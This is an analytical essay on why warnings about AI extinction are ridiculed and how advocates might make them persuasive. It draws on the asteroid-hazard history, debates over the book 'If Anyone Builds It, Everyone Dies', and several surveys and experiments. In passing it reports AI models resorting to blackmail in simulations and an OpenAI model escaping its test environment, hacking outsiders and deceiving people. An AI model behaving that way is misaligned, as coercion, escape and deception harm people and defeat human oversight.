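*History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) is an insider's account. Columnists and humorists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about impacts in a speech. In 1992, experts met at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, to discuss how to stop an approaching asteroid. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to practise by deflecting one with a bomb. The organisers kept the press out, which fed suspicions that weapons designers were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War. Chapman writes that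 NASA wanted little to do with the subject, partly because of the giggle factor. It sent Congress brief, watered-down reports and issued no press releases.

Even in this case, the ridicule may have had causes other than the subject. The press had been mocking Quayle long before he mentioned asteroids, and Teller's bomb was easier to mock than the astronomers' telescopes. Around the end of 1992, the psychologist Paul Slovic surveyed 200 students at the University of Oregon, only a quarter of whom had already heard of the danger. After reading a short briefing, they ranked it 14th of 24 hazards, above floods and air travel. They generally believed the scientists but opposed using weapons in space. So people who had read about the danger in private could take it seriously while officials and columnists were still laughing at it.

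In 1994, Lindley Johnson, then an Air Force major, published a paper on how to divert an asteroid. He says in Smithsonian magazine's *Defenders of the Planet* that the idea still "had a bit of a giggle factor" at the time. Later that year, in July, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth, visible through back-yard telescopes. Johnson says the collision convinced many people who had scoffed.

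Ridicule of the asteroid threat took years to fade. France (2000), in *Planetary Defense*, an article by an Air Force officer, reports that senior defence officials and scientists still raised their eyebrows at the subject, and that even its strongest supporters sometimes chuckled about it. That same year, astronomers in the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* were still complaining of the giggle factor. But according to Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, a search for the largest asteroids was by then widely considered a "no brainer", though few had seen it that way when a study led by Morrison proposed one in 1992. Funding for asteroid detection later rose more than tenfold in a decade, to nearly $50 million.

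The change probably came from discoveries and events rather than better wording, since scientists had been making much the same argument for decades. Geologists had identified the crater from the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs, and then millions of people watched a comet hit a planet. People also came to take the subject seriously despite its links to science fiction. Morrison's team took the name Spaceguard for its proposed search from an Arthur C. Clarke novel, and Congress held new hearings in May 1998, shortly before the release of *Armageddon*, a film that Chapman calls preposterous in almost every respect.

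So even if AI extinction draws ridicule today, it need not always do so. The change may be harder for AI than it was for asteroids, though. The impacts on Jupiter showed people the danger at full scale without hurting anyone, but nobody would survive an AI extinction to be persuaded by it. Smaller AI incidents might still persuade some people, as the rise in awareness over the summer of 2026 suggests. Taking the AI risk seriously can also mean accusing the people who build it, which was not a problem with asteroids. And the asteroid search cost only about $3 million a year when Morrison wrote, while a pause in AI development would cost powerful companies a great deal of money.

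### Why did people take nuclear war seriously?

Nuclear war is a harder case for Trippenbach and colleagues, because they list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, among the films that mobilised the public. The film depicted mass death, and no full nuclear war had ever happened. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions had lived through the bombing of cities in Europe and Asia.

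This is a reasonable answer about personal reference, but it is weaker for the film's American audience, few of whom had lived in a bombed city. Anyone under 38 was born after the war. Most viewers knew about bombing from photographs, lessons and relatives, so second-hand knowledge can apparently be enough. The answer also doesn't defend the argument about death. If reminders of death make people reject a message, a film about millions of Americans dying should have failed, whatever its viewers remembered.

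### What follows if the subject is to blame?

If the subject does cause most of the ridicule for now, rewording the extinction warning won't help much. Advocates who start from this premise recommend different strategies. Some conclude that they should speak plainly, since a softer message would be less accurate and just as likely to be ridiculed. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that advocates should lead with other harms, such as lost jobs and danger to children. They cite their own message test, in which extinction came last of six themes.

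The choice between emphasizing everyday harms and warning plainly about extinction depends partly on what the public would demand in response. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to make AI a more pressing political issue and create demand for measures against its larger risks. But a law that keeps chatbots away from children could satisfy worried parents and still let companies build superintelligence. People who warn plainly about extinction avoid that problem because their supporters know what the policy is for, but they may win too few supporters to get it passed.

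If the ridicule is temporary, advocates also need to be ready when it weakens. Congress asked NASA for a new asteroid plan before the last fragments had hit Jupiter. The committee took about a year to report, and Chapman recalls that public fascination had waned by then. NASA sent the plan to Congress but recommended against starting the search, because money was tight.

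## Why might the wording, the delivery or the speaker be to blame?

Other advocates think the warning could be taken more seriously now, without an event like the comet hitting Jupiter. Some want milder claims, some want blunter ones, and others would change the arguments for each audience or the people who make them. Most of their evidence is anecdotal, but researchers could test a prediction from each diagnosis and might find it wrong.

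### Too extreme or too certain

Critics of the Time article expected its most dramatic lines to damage the movement's credibility, and even some admirers had reservations. Thane Ruthenis called for more articles like it in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025), but complained in the discussion that followed about how much opponents had made of Yudkowsky's willingness to enforce a ban even at the risk of nuclear war.

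The article's bluntness also won people over. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), John Sherman was a television and video producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he came across the article. He now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction.

The argument started again in September 2025 over the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this time mostly among people already worried about AI. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) answered three complaints: that Yudkowsky and Soares were exaggerating, that their overconfidence would damage other advocates' credibility, and that the public would now hear a cruder warning than the one many advocates believed.

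Raemon rejects the charge of exaggeration because Yudkowsky and Soares have written for years that they literally believe the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is also narrower than the title suggests. It covers only a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", so a reader who expects much safer methods to arrive first can still agree with it. In their online supplement, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when nobody would stop to add that a brilliant doctor might save the friend.

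The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that the book's authors were acting reasonably given their beliefs, but were far too confident. He read the book as putting the chance of everyone dying above 98%. He thought this was very hard to defend on such a complex question, and that thoughtful readers would reject the message because of it. He argued that a figure above 20% would be much easier to defend and would support many of the same conclusions. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 20% chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of more than 1.6 billion lives.

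Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thought Raemon's defence relied on switching between an easily defended claim about current techniques and a broader claim that everyone will die on the present course, barring a miracle or a long pause. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares clearly meant the broader one. Greenblatt expects AI systems to do a huge amount of safety research before anyone builds a superintelligence, so the techniques may be very different by then. Raemon conceded that people could reasonably disagree about how different they would have to be.

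None of these critics found the warning funny, and Nanda thought the book probably did more good than harm, so their dispute is weak evidence about ridicule. A newcomer who laughs at the title has probably not compared 98% with 20%. Delivery can also fail by being tedious. Transformer's *Book Review* accepted the warning but called the book "such a chore to read".

Milder claims also have problems. People often hear appeals to worry about something terrible but very unlikely, and a commenter in another of these discussions observed that they learn to ignore them. A lower probability may also support a weaker demand. In an exchange in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that he knew nobody who both put the risk at 10% and thought only a global moratorium could reduce it.

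Advocates who want a less certain message need a speaker who believes it, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not. Raemon, who puts the chance of everyone dying at about 60%, would welcome such a speaker. Raemon expects blunt and moderate advocates to help each other, as Malcolm X and Martin Luther King may have done.

To test whether certainty is the problem, the same speaker could tell one audience that superintelligence will kill everyone, a similar audience that there is a 20% chance it will, and a third that it could. If all three audiences laughed about the same amount, the critics who blame the laughter on certainty would be wrong.

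### Too timid

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, thinks most advocates seem too ashamed of their belief that AI will kill everyone. He argues that listeners copy a speaker's attitude, so they will treat the belief as shameful if the speaker does. They are more likely to take the danger seriously if advocates treat it as obvious and serious. When someone is dismissive, he suggests asking what they know that the worried Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies don't.

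Soares uses "courage" mainly to mean naming the danger plainly, which a speaker can do politely. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI might improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

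The guests had misjudged their listener. But the official already believed the warning, so the dinner doesn't show that a bold speaker could have convinced a sceptic. Some people also tell Soares that such officials are probably saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

His better evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. He recalls approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration, so he disagreed with an extreme claim without ridiculing it.

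Other groups were less forthcoming. Few of the celebrities whom Soares emailed without an introduction replied, and most AI workers and elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly. Each may have overestimated how many colleagues would laugh, which would be an example of the pluralistic ignorance described earlier. Or they may have disagreed with Soares and praised the book out of politeness.

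Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to shape the bill accordingly. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a slightly milder version might have become law.

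Soares instead pointed to politicians who attacked AI regulation as a gift to China or to the biggest technology companies. He argued that they had evidently not understood that the regulation was about extinction, and that a bill looks "fishy" when it responds to that threat by requiring annual reports. He admits that the episode fits both interpretations.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked who a stronger bill would have won over, since the companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill would surely have opposed a stronger one too. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate. They were partly judging the bill by different goals.

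Several commenters objected that Soares was confusing how confident a speaker sounds with how extreme the claim is. One agreed that advocates should not sound ashamed, but did not believe that everyone would die. That commenter could say with equal conviction that the threat was real and society should do more about it.

Another commenter distinguished how confident a speaker sounds from how strange the speaker's claims are. A speaker can admit to being unsure and still describe a superintelligence turning the stars into paperclips, or can demand with complete confidence that AI companies face the same kind of rules as vaccine makers, without ever mentioning extinction. The commenter thought most advocates were too reluctant to describe strange futures, however confident they sounded.

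Shlegeris warned against treating a claim as obvious when the listener finds it strange. The listener may wonder whether the speaker takes them for an idiot, and may feel less free to ask why anyone would believe the claim. Shlegeris tries to signal which of his claims are harder to accept. Soares replied that nobody should fake certainty. He mainly wanted people who argue over whether the risk is 25% or 90% to remember that they agree the race to superintelligence is reckless.

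Some evidence suggests that a speaker can admit the warning sounds strange without losing the audience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to rate a message as they heard it. The August script, which acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, made the case for catastrophic risk better than the July script did. But it also added a real incident, which Engagious credits for most of the improvement.

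The advice on delivery is easy to test by having an actor read the same warning confidently to one audience and apologetically to another. If both audiences reacted alike, Soares would be wrong about shame. To test the advice on content, the actor would stay confident and warn some audiences about extinction and others about terrorists using AI. Soares expects the extinction warning to be at least as well received, so more laughter and less support for that warning would count against him.

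### Is it dishonest to start with smaller harms?

Many advocates who fear extinction talk about something else in public. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, calls this dishonest and thinks people notice. An advocate who considers deepfakes a side issue will sound slightly unconvincing when arguing about them, and listeners will conclude that the advocate is confused or hiding something, and therefore a poor ally.

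He also considers it unnecessary to start with familiar problems, because officials have responded better to frank conversations about superintelligence. Starting there also directs people to remedies that would not stop superintelligence, and there may be too little time to spend years leading the public from those problems to the risk of extinction.

Soares adds that friends in policy spent years warning about terrorists using chatbots without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. The criticism is fair, but plain warnings have not prevented superintelligence yet either.

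A former staff member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, tried for about a year to recruit people through concerns other than extinction, then gave up. The hope was that these recruits would come to care about extinction, as some people who become vegan for the environment later come to care about animals. But recruiting them proved harder than expected. The organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, and nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention.

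The staff member now wants extinction at the centre of everything PauseAI does, including protests about other issues. When the group accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment, it used its signs, speeches and comic sketch to present extinction as a main reason to care.

This experience is useful, but it mostly concerns artists and copyright. PauseAI did not send a similar group a message about extinction, and such a message might have failed just as badly. Messages about jobs and children could also work much better than messages about copyright, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that those two themes had the most potential to mobilise people.

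The best answer to the charge of dishonesty is that these harms are real, as Soares accepts, so a parent who campaigns against dangerous chatbots isn't deceiving anyone. In the Transformer article, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people are feeling these harms now, which "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He thinks unaccountable companies are the cause of lost jobs and harm to children as well as the extinction risk.

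Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and showed about half of them statements about AI. People who agreed that AI poses severe dangers also tended to agree with statements about privacy and biased algorithms. The public therefore doesn't seem to choose between the two kinds of worry, and an advocate who raises both is talking to many people who already care about both.

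So Soares's objection applies to hiding a motive rather than to talking about jobs. Sherman says openly that extinction is his main concern and that other issues are "side roads" to it. A harder case is a group that exists to prevent extinction but runs advertisements about children and never mentions its main purpose. Supporters who found out might feel tricked even if everything in the advertisements were true.

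An experiment could show people such an advertisement and then tell half of them what the group worries about most. If that half trusted the group as much as the other half did, Soares would have less reason to expect a backlash. His point about remedies would still stand. The commentator Anton Leicht makes a similar point, fearing that a movement built around everyone's complaints about AI would get laws on everything except extinction.

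### The wrong argument for the audience

Ruthenis thinks advocates often make the wrong kind of argument for their audience, and distinguishes two kinds based on a paper about changing public opinion. Persuasion gives people new beliefs or changes the ones they have. The second kind changes how much weight people give to beliefs they already hold. Ruthenis calls this "framing", but "reweighting" is a clearer name because this is much narrower than wording and tone in general.

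For instance, many people assume that programmers wrote every line of a chatbot and can control all of it. Telling them that its makers don't understand how it works is persuasion. Machine-learning researchers already know that, so Ruthenis suggests stressing to them that the current approach to AI will kill them before it delivers the long lives and riches they hope for. This is reweighting, though Ruthenis expects most attempts at it to go badly.

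According to Ruthenis, persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially the first time. A failed attempt leaves them better informed and therefore harder to persuade. Reweighting, by contrast, works better the more people know. Ruthenis concludes that advocates should concentrate on the general public and worry about first impressions. If people first hear of extinction risk from protesters who look like cranks, a better argument may not persuade them later. A protest organiser replied that there was no evidence for this fear.

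Some evidence does fit the broader theory. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey conducted before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. Newcomers became more worried, while self-described experts did not.

But Ruthenis probably gave up on the other audiences too soon. In February 2025, Ruthenis wrote that nearly all the researchers who cared had made up their minds, and that J.D. Vance and Elon Musk would not change theirs. A commenter replied that machine-learning researchers change their views all the time. Within months, Vance had read *AI 2027*. When an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares took this as a good sign because he thought Vance was discussing the real problem, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance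 was intent on racing.

Audiences can also differ in ways that have little to do with how much they know. Another commenter described office workers whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work and then blame them for the results. These workers dislike AI, which should make them more receptive to the warning, but an advocate who tells them that AI is improving fast sounds like their bosses.

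If Ruthenis is right, persuasion should work better than reweighting among newcomers and worse among researchers. An experiment could randomly assign the two kinds of message within each group, and it would count against the theory if the same kind worked better in both. To test the concern about first impressions, half of the newcomers could see a clumsy warning a week before a good one. If the good warning worked as well on them as on the other newcomers, a bad first encounter would matter less than Ruthenis thinks.

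### The wrong speaker

Perhaps people would take the same words more seriously from someone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a loose group of "weird people", one of whom insists on wearing a sparkly top hat in public. When the reviewer, Scott Alexander, once asked the institute why he should fund it rather than rivals with Harvard graduates or a celebrity scientist, it answered that it offered "moral clarity".

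A reader of one of Rethink Priorities' surveys suggested that people decide what to think about AI partly by asking whether people like them are worried. Most of the warnings came from "nerdy white men" like himself, he said, so the movement needed other messengers. The researchers replied that their data did not fit this explanation. If male speakers were putting women off, women should be less worried than men, but women expected more harm from AI and were more supportive of regulation and a pause.

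Later surveys had similar results. Rethink Priorities found in 2025 that women worried more than men and agreed more with statements about AI's risks. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports a similar gap in February 2026. The 2025 results on race can't be used because the report is inconsistent. White people worried more according to its summary, but non-white people did according to its body.

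The gap between men and women is good evidence that male messengers have not stopped women from worrying. But women might worry even more if they heard the warning from other women, or their worry may be unrelated to the movement. People who worry also don't necessarily join the movement. According to Transformer, a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. So the choice of speaker may affect who takes part more than what people believe.

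Listeners may also distrust a speaker's motives. Some people who warn about AI also build it, and the researcher Daniel Filan compared this to the founders of the largest oil companies being deeply worried about climate change. In that case, outsiders would suspect something was wrong.

In July, Engagious tested a script that relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked outsiders and deceived people. The talk of catastrophe then stopped sounding like scaremongering. Conservatives may distrust those executives in particular, or a real event may be more convincing than anyone's opinion.

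Independent scientists are an alternative, but the evidence on them is mixed. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory reports that, in the group's research, a leading AI professor speaking through a trusted news outlet worked best. Yet *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, based on a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general. Their main concern was that AI science was causing unintended consequences. A professor who warns about such consequences might escape the distrust, because the public already partly agrees.

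Sherman would rather recruit "regular people" to speak in their own communities. His own career shows the risk that new speakers may sound less strange than the old ones and still damage the cause. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language.

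Rethink Priorities' researchers pointed out that it would be fairly simple to test whether the messenger matters. If people found the same warning equally believable and equally laughable whether it came from a male AI researcher, a female nurse or a retired general, the speaker would not be the problem. If women responded no better to the nurse than men did, the idea that people listen to those who resemble them would be much less plausible.

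## What happens when people are shown the argument?

When researchers show people the argument that AI could cause extinction and question them immediately afterwards, most either keep their views or become somewhat more worried. Few become less worried unless they have also read the opposing argument. Nearly all of them answered in private, though, and the size of the change depends heavily on how the researchers asked about it.

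### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard to hear Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

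*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers 89 audience members who answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unhindered. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Their average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

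Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the argument, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. This group also became noticeably more confident in their answers. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, which is too few to show that the talk made experts less convinced.

Even the pattern among newcomers may be partly an artifact, because the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone whose view had just changed a lot could easily conclude that they had known very little beforehand.

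The audience was also unusually sympathetic. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who find the idea laughable rarely attend an evening talk about it. Any who did come may be missing from the results, which exclude 40 people who completed the first survey but not the second. Those 40 may have left because they didn't believe the argument, or for unrelated reasons.

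Soares and Kestin, who wrote up the results, had no comparison group. Some people may have given a higher number at the end because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly thought it should be high.

### Readers with and without the warning

Researchers can deal with that last problem by giving similar people something else to read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it, and found little or no difference. They also gave 100 Americans with no background in computer science a set of alarming articles labelled "Doomsday". The set contained excerpts from a CAIS paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as he left Google, and an Anthropic article about simulations in which AI models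 resorted to blackmail. Four larger groups read neutral explanations of chatbots or of the systems that recommend films and products.

Among the 97 Doomsday readers who passed a comprehension test, ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Among people who read the neutral packets, the two ratings rose by averages of about 0.10 and 0.18. Relative to the neutral packets, the alarming articles therefore lowered each rating by about half a point.

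Compared with the other readers, the Doomsday readers probably became more worried that humans could lose control of AI, the question closest to extinction. Agreement that this could happen fell after every packet, probably because Hou and colleagues used more extreme statements after the reading than before it. For example, people first considered whether humans might rely too much on AI for important decisions, and later whether humans might be unable to turn it off. But agreement fell by only 0.14 among the Doomsday readers, compared with between 0.29 and 0.75 after the neutral packets.

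Participants' views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts hardly changed, so they were not simply giving gloomy answers to please the researchers. The main weakness is that nobody asked them how likely they thought extinction was. The neutral packets contained no warning, so they also can't show whether a different warning would have worked better.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked more directly about catastrophe and had a much larger sample. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants, chosen at random, read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

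The headlines about a threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and the rest not moving. The effect is small, but people saw only five headlines. Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale, where the result was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. They worried, too, that their question about capability mixed up how likely a catastrophe was with how bad it would be.

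Longer texts may do more. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, one group read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's dangers, while another read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article's readers rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life 0.80 points lower than the other group did. Their support for federal regulation was 0.21 points higher. Much of the article was about everyday problems such as students no longer learning to write, so the results are only indirect evidence about extinction warnings. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, which would have removed people who found it silly and clicked straight past it.

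A single sentence of warning does very little to change support for AI. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 55% of people who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no message. Showing some people pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference to their opinions. But the experiment measured support for AI, so it did not directly test whether the films make the warning seem ridiculous.

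### How the question changes the result

Some advocates have reported much larger effects. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 people one of four short texts about the risk. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said they had become more concerned, while 2% said they had become less so.

The result looks much less impressive given how the survey measured concern. Wilson did not measure anyone's concern before the reading. The survey asked people afterwards whether the reading had affected their concern, and offered three answers meaning "more concerned" and one meaning "less". Many people will politely agree that something they have just read affected them, and twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who had a further reason to be polite.

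In its main poll, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, had about 500 Americans estimate the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one short argument and estimated again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports that 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

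Some of that movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions than people who typed a number or pressed a button, most likely because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

AI Impacts also included a fake argument. The survey introduced it like the rest, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the three worst at raising their estimates of the risk. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. So people who call an argument for extinction risk compelling may not have been persuaded by it, or even have read it closely.

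| Study | What people saw | How the researchers measured change | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | An hour-long talk and discussion | Estimates before and after | 33% | 7% |
| Wilson | One short text | A question afterwards about whether concern had changed | 79% | 2% |
| AI Impacts, main poll | One short argument | Estimates before and after | 20% | 15% |
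| AI Impacts, first poll | One short argument with counterarguments | Estimates before and after | 18% | 53% |

The argument that experts are worried, which advocates use constantly, did worst in the main poll. A reader of the results offered a good explanation. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", but their own estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so many of them would have learned that experts were less worried than they were. Wilson's text about expert opinion did not do noticeably worse than the other three, so the problem may be the number rather than the appeal to experts. If so, advocates who quote a modest probability to sound credible could reassure part of their audience.

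### What happens when people also hear the other side?

The last row of the table is the clearest case of people becoming less worried. In its first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. If those who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 80 polls. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance.

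Many of the people who lowered their estimates still said they found the argument fairly compelling, so they do not seem to have been scoffing at it. They had read a case for worrying and then a reply to it. One reader suggested adding an answer to each counterargument to see whether the estimates would rise again. The Harvard event was a little like that, since Soares could respond to Kestin's objections, and estimates did rise. But the two audiences were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

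In a live debate in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The audience voted at the start and the end. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% agreed at the start that the threat was real. Global Nerdy reports that the sceptics won because they had gained 4% of the vote by the end.

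That is a small loss given that two prominent scientists had spent the evening attacking the idea. It also suggests that a public setting does not automatically make people dismiss the danger. However, voting is more private than laughing, and people who attend a formal debate have chosen to treat its subject as worth debating.

### Did the Time article put ordinary readers off?

In April 2023, a few weeks after Yudkowsky's Time article led to laughter in the White House press room, the Existential Risk Observatory tested that article and six other news items. It showed each of them to 50 Americans and asked, before and after, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. All seven items raised the average estimate. Yudkowsky's article raised it most, by 11 percentage points. The items from CNN and CNBC each raised it by nine points, and another Time article, co-written by the Observatory's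 founder, raised it by about four.

So the bluntness that worried many advocates did not, on average, put these readers off. But with only 50 readers for each item, the ranking means little. If the changes in people's estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of each average would be 20/√50, or about 2.8 points. The gap between 11 and nine would be meaningless, and even the gap between 11 and four could be chance. The articles also differed in author, length and argument, and nobody tested a gentler version of Yudkowsky's article against the original.

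The outlet may have mattered too. More than 80% of the people who saw the items from The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Yudkowsky in Time expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with fewer than 60% for Fox News. The two Fox News items raised concern least, but Fox News also ran different stories, so the content could explain the difference. A CNN clip in the group's first study was similarly hard to interpret. One commenter credited its success to the reputation of Stephen Hawking, who appeared in it, while another thought the writer James Barrat had simply spoken well.

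That first study, from December 2022, consisted of ten surveys of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The Existential Risk Observatory found that the average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. It also asked people to rank likely causes of extinction, and counted an average of 40% as more aware because they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time.

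The measure of awareness would have missed any backlash, because it counted someone who ranked AI lower after seeing the item as showing no effect. It may also have exaggerated the items' success. A person who has just watched a video about AI causing extinction will think of AI when asked what might cause extinction, even if the video didn't convince them.

The group didn't check whether the change lasted, but it cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. The other studies of talks, articles and headlines also measured only immediate reactions, so a reader who was worried at the end of a survey may have forgotten about it soon afterwards.

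### What sceptics say when asked why

None of these researchers recorded whether anyone laughed. The closest thing to a count of ridicule comes from a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, in which 1,101 Americans said whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and briefly explained why. Rethink Priorities then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed into categories. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

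| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the CAIS statement was partly a response to its wording. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* points out that the statement puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that many people objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. A person could say this and still want the government to act on AI. A statement without the comparison might have drawn fewer objections, though it would also have given less idea of how serious the danger is. Other respondents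 named climate change, which may help explain why 43.3% of the younger sceptics mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older ones.

Different wording would probably have helped less with people who denied that AI could cause extinction, because they rejected the claim itself. Some of them still wanted safeguards. One thought AI should be "carefully used and monitored", and another was more afraid of governments using the technology against their own people.

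Many who answered "not yet" seemed to think that nobody needed to worry about AI until it could cause extinction. They rarely explained why it would be safe to wait. One recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Others said AI was only rewriting information or could not make its own decisions. Those claims would be harder to make now that AI agents carry out long tasks and have broken into outside computer systems, so the "not yet" objection may have become less common since 2023.

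Only 2.9% of the sceptics, or about ten people, dismissed the fear as science fiction, which is less than 1% of everyone who took the survey. Some were mocking, such as the person who thought the worriers "watch a little too many sci fi movies". Another made the reasonable point that a popular theme in fiction is not necessarily likely to come true. Some answers under other headings were also scornful, including one about "catastrophic fairy tales" from someone who thought people would stay in control. But even if the true number of mocking answers were about thirty, that would be under 3% of all participants.

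This is good evidence that most people who reject the warning have an ordinary disagreement with it, at least when a researcher asks them to explain themselves. It is weaker evidence about their first reaction because, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, people may not know the real reasons for their opinions. Someone who found the statement absurd might have looked for a more respectable objection when asked to write down a reason, and could have found one in the statement's mention of pandemics and nuclear war.

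The same objection can become ridicule in front of an audience. One participant wrote that AI did not seem close to causing extinction because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down text messages. The researchers reasonably classified this as "not yet", but at a press briefing it would probably have drawn laughter.

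## Do other AI risks persuade better than extinction?

When people compare short messages about AI, they tend to find lost jobs and harm to children more compelling than extinction. This is some evidence for leading with everyday harms, but a message that people find less compelling can still persuade them. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that an account of a real incident can make catastrophe plausible to people who would dismiss a warning from an AI executive.

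### How the messages ranked

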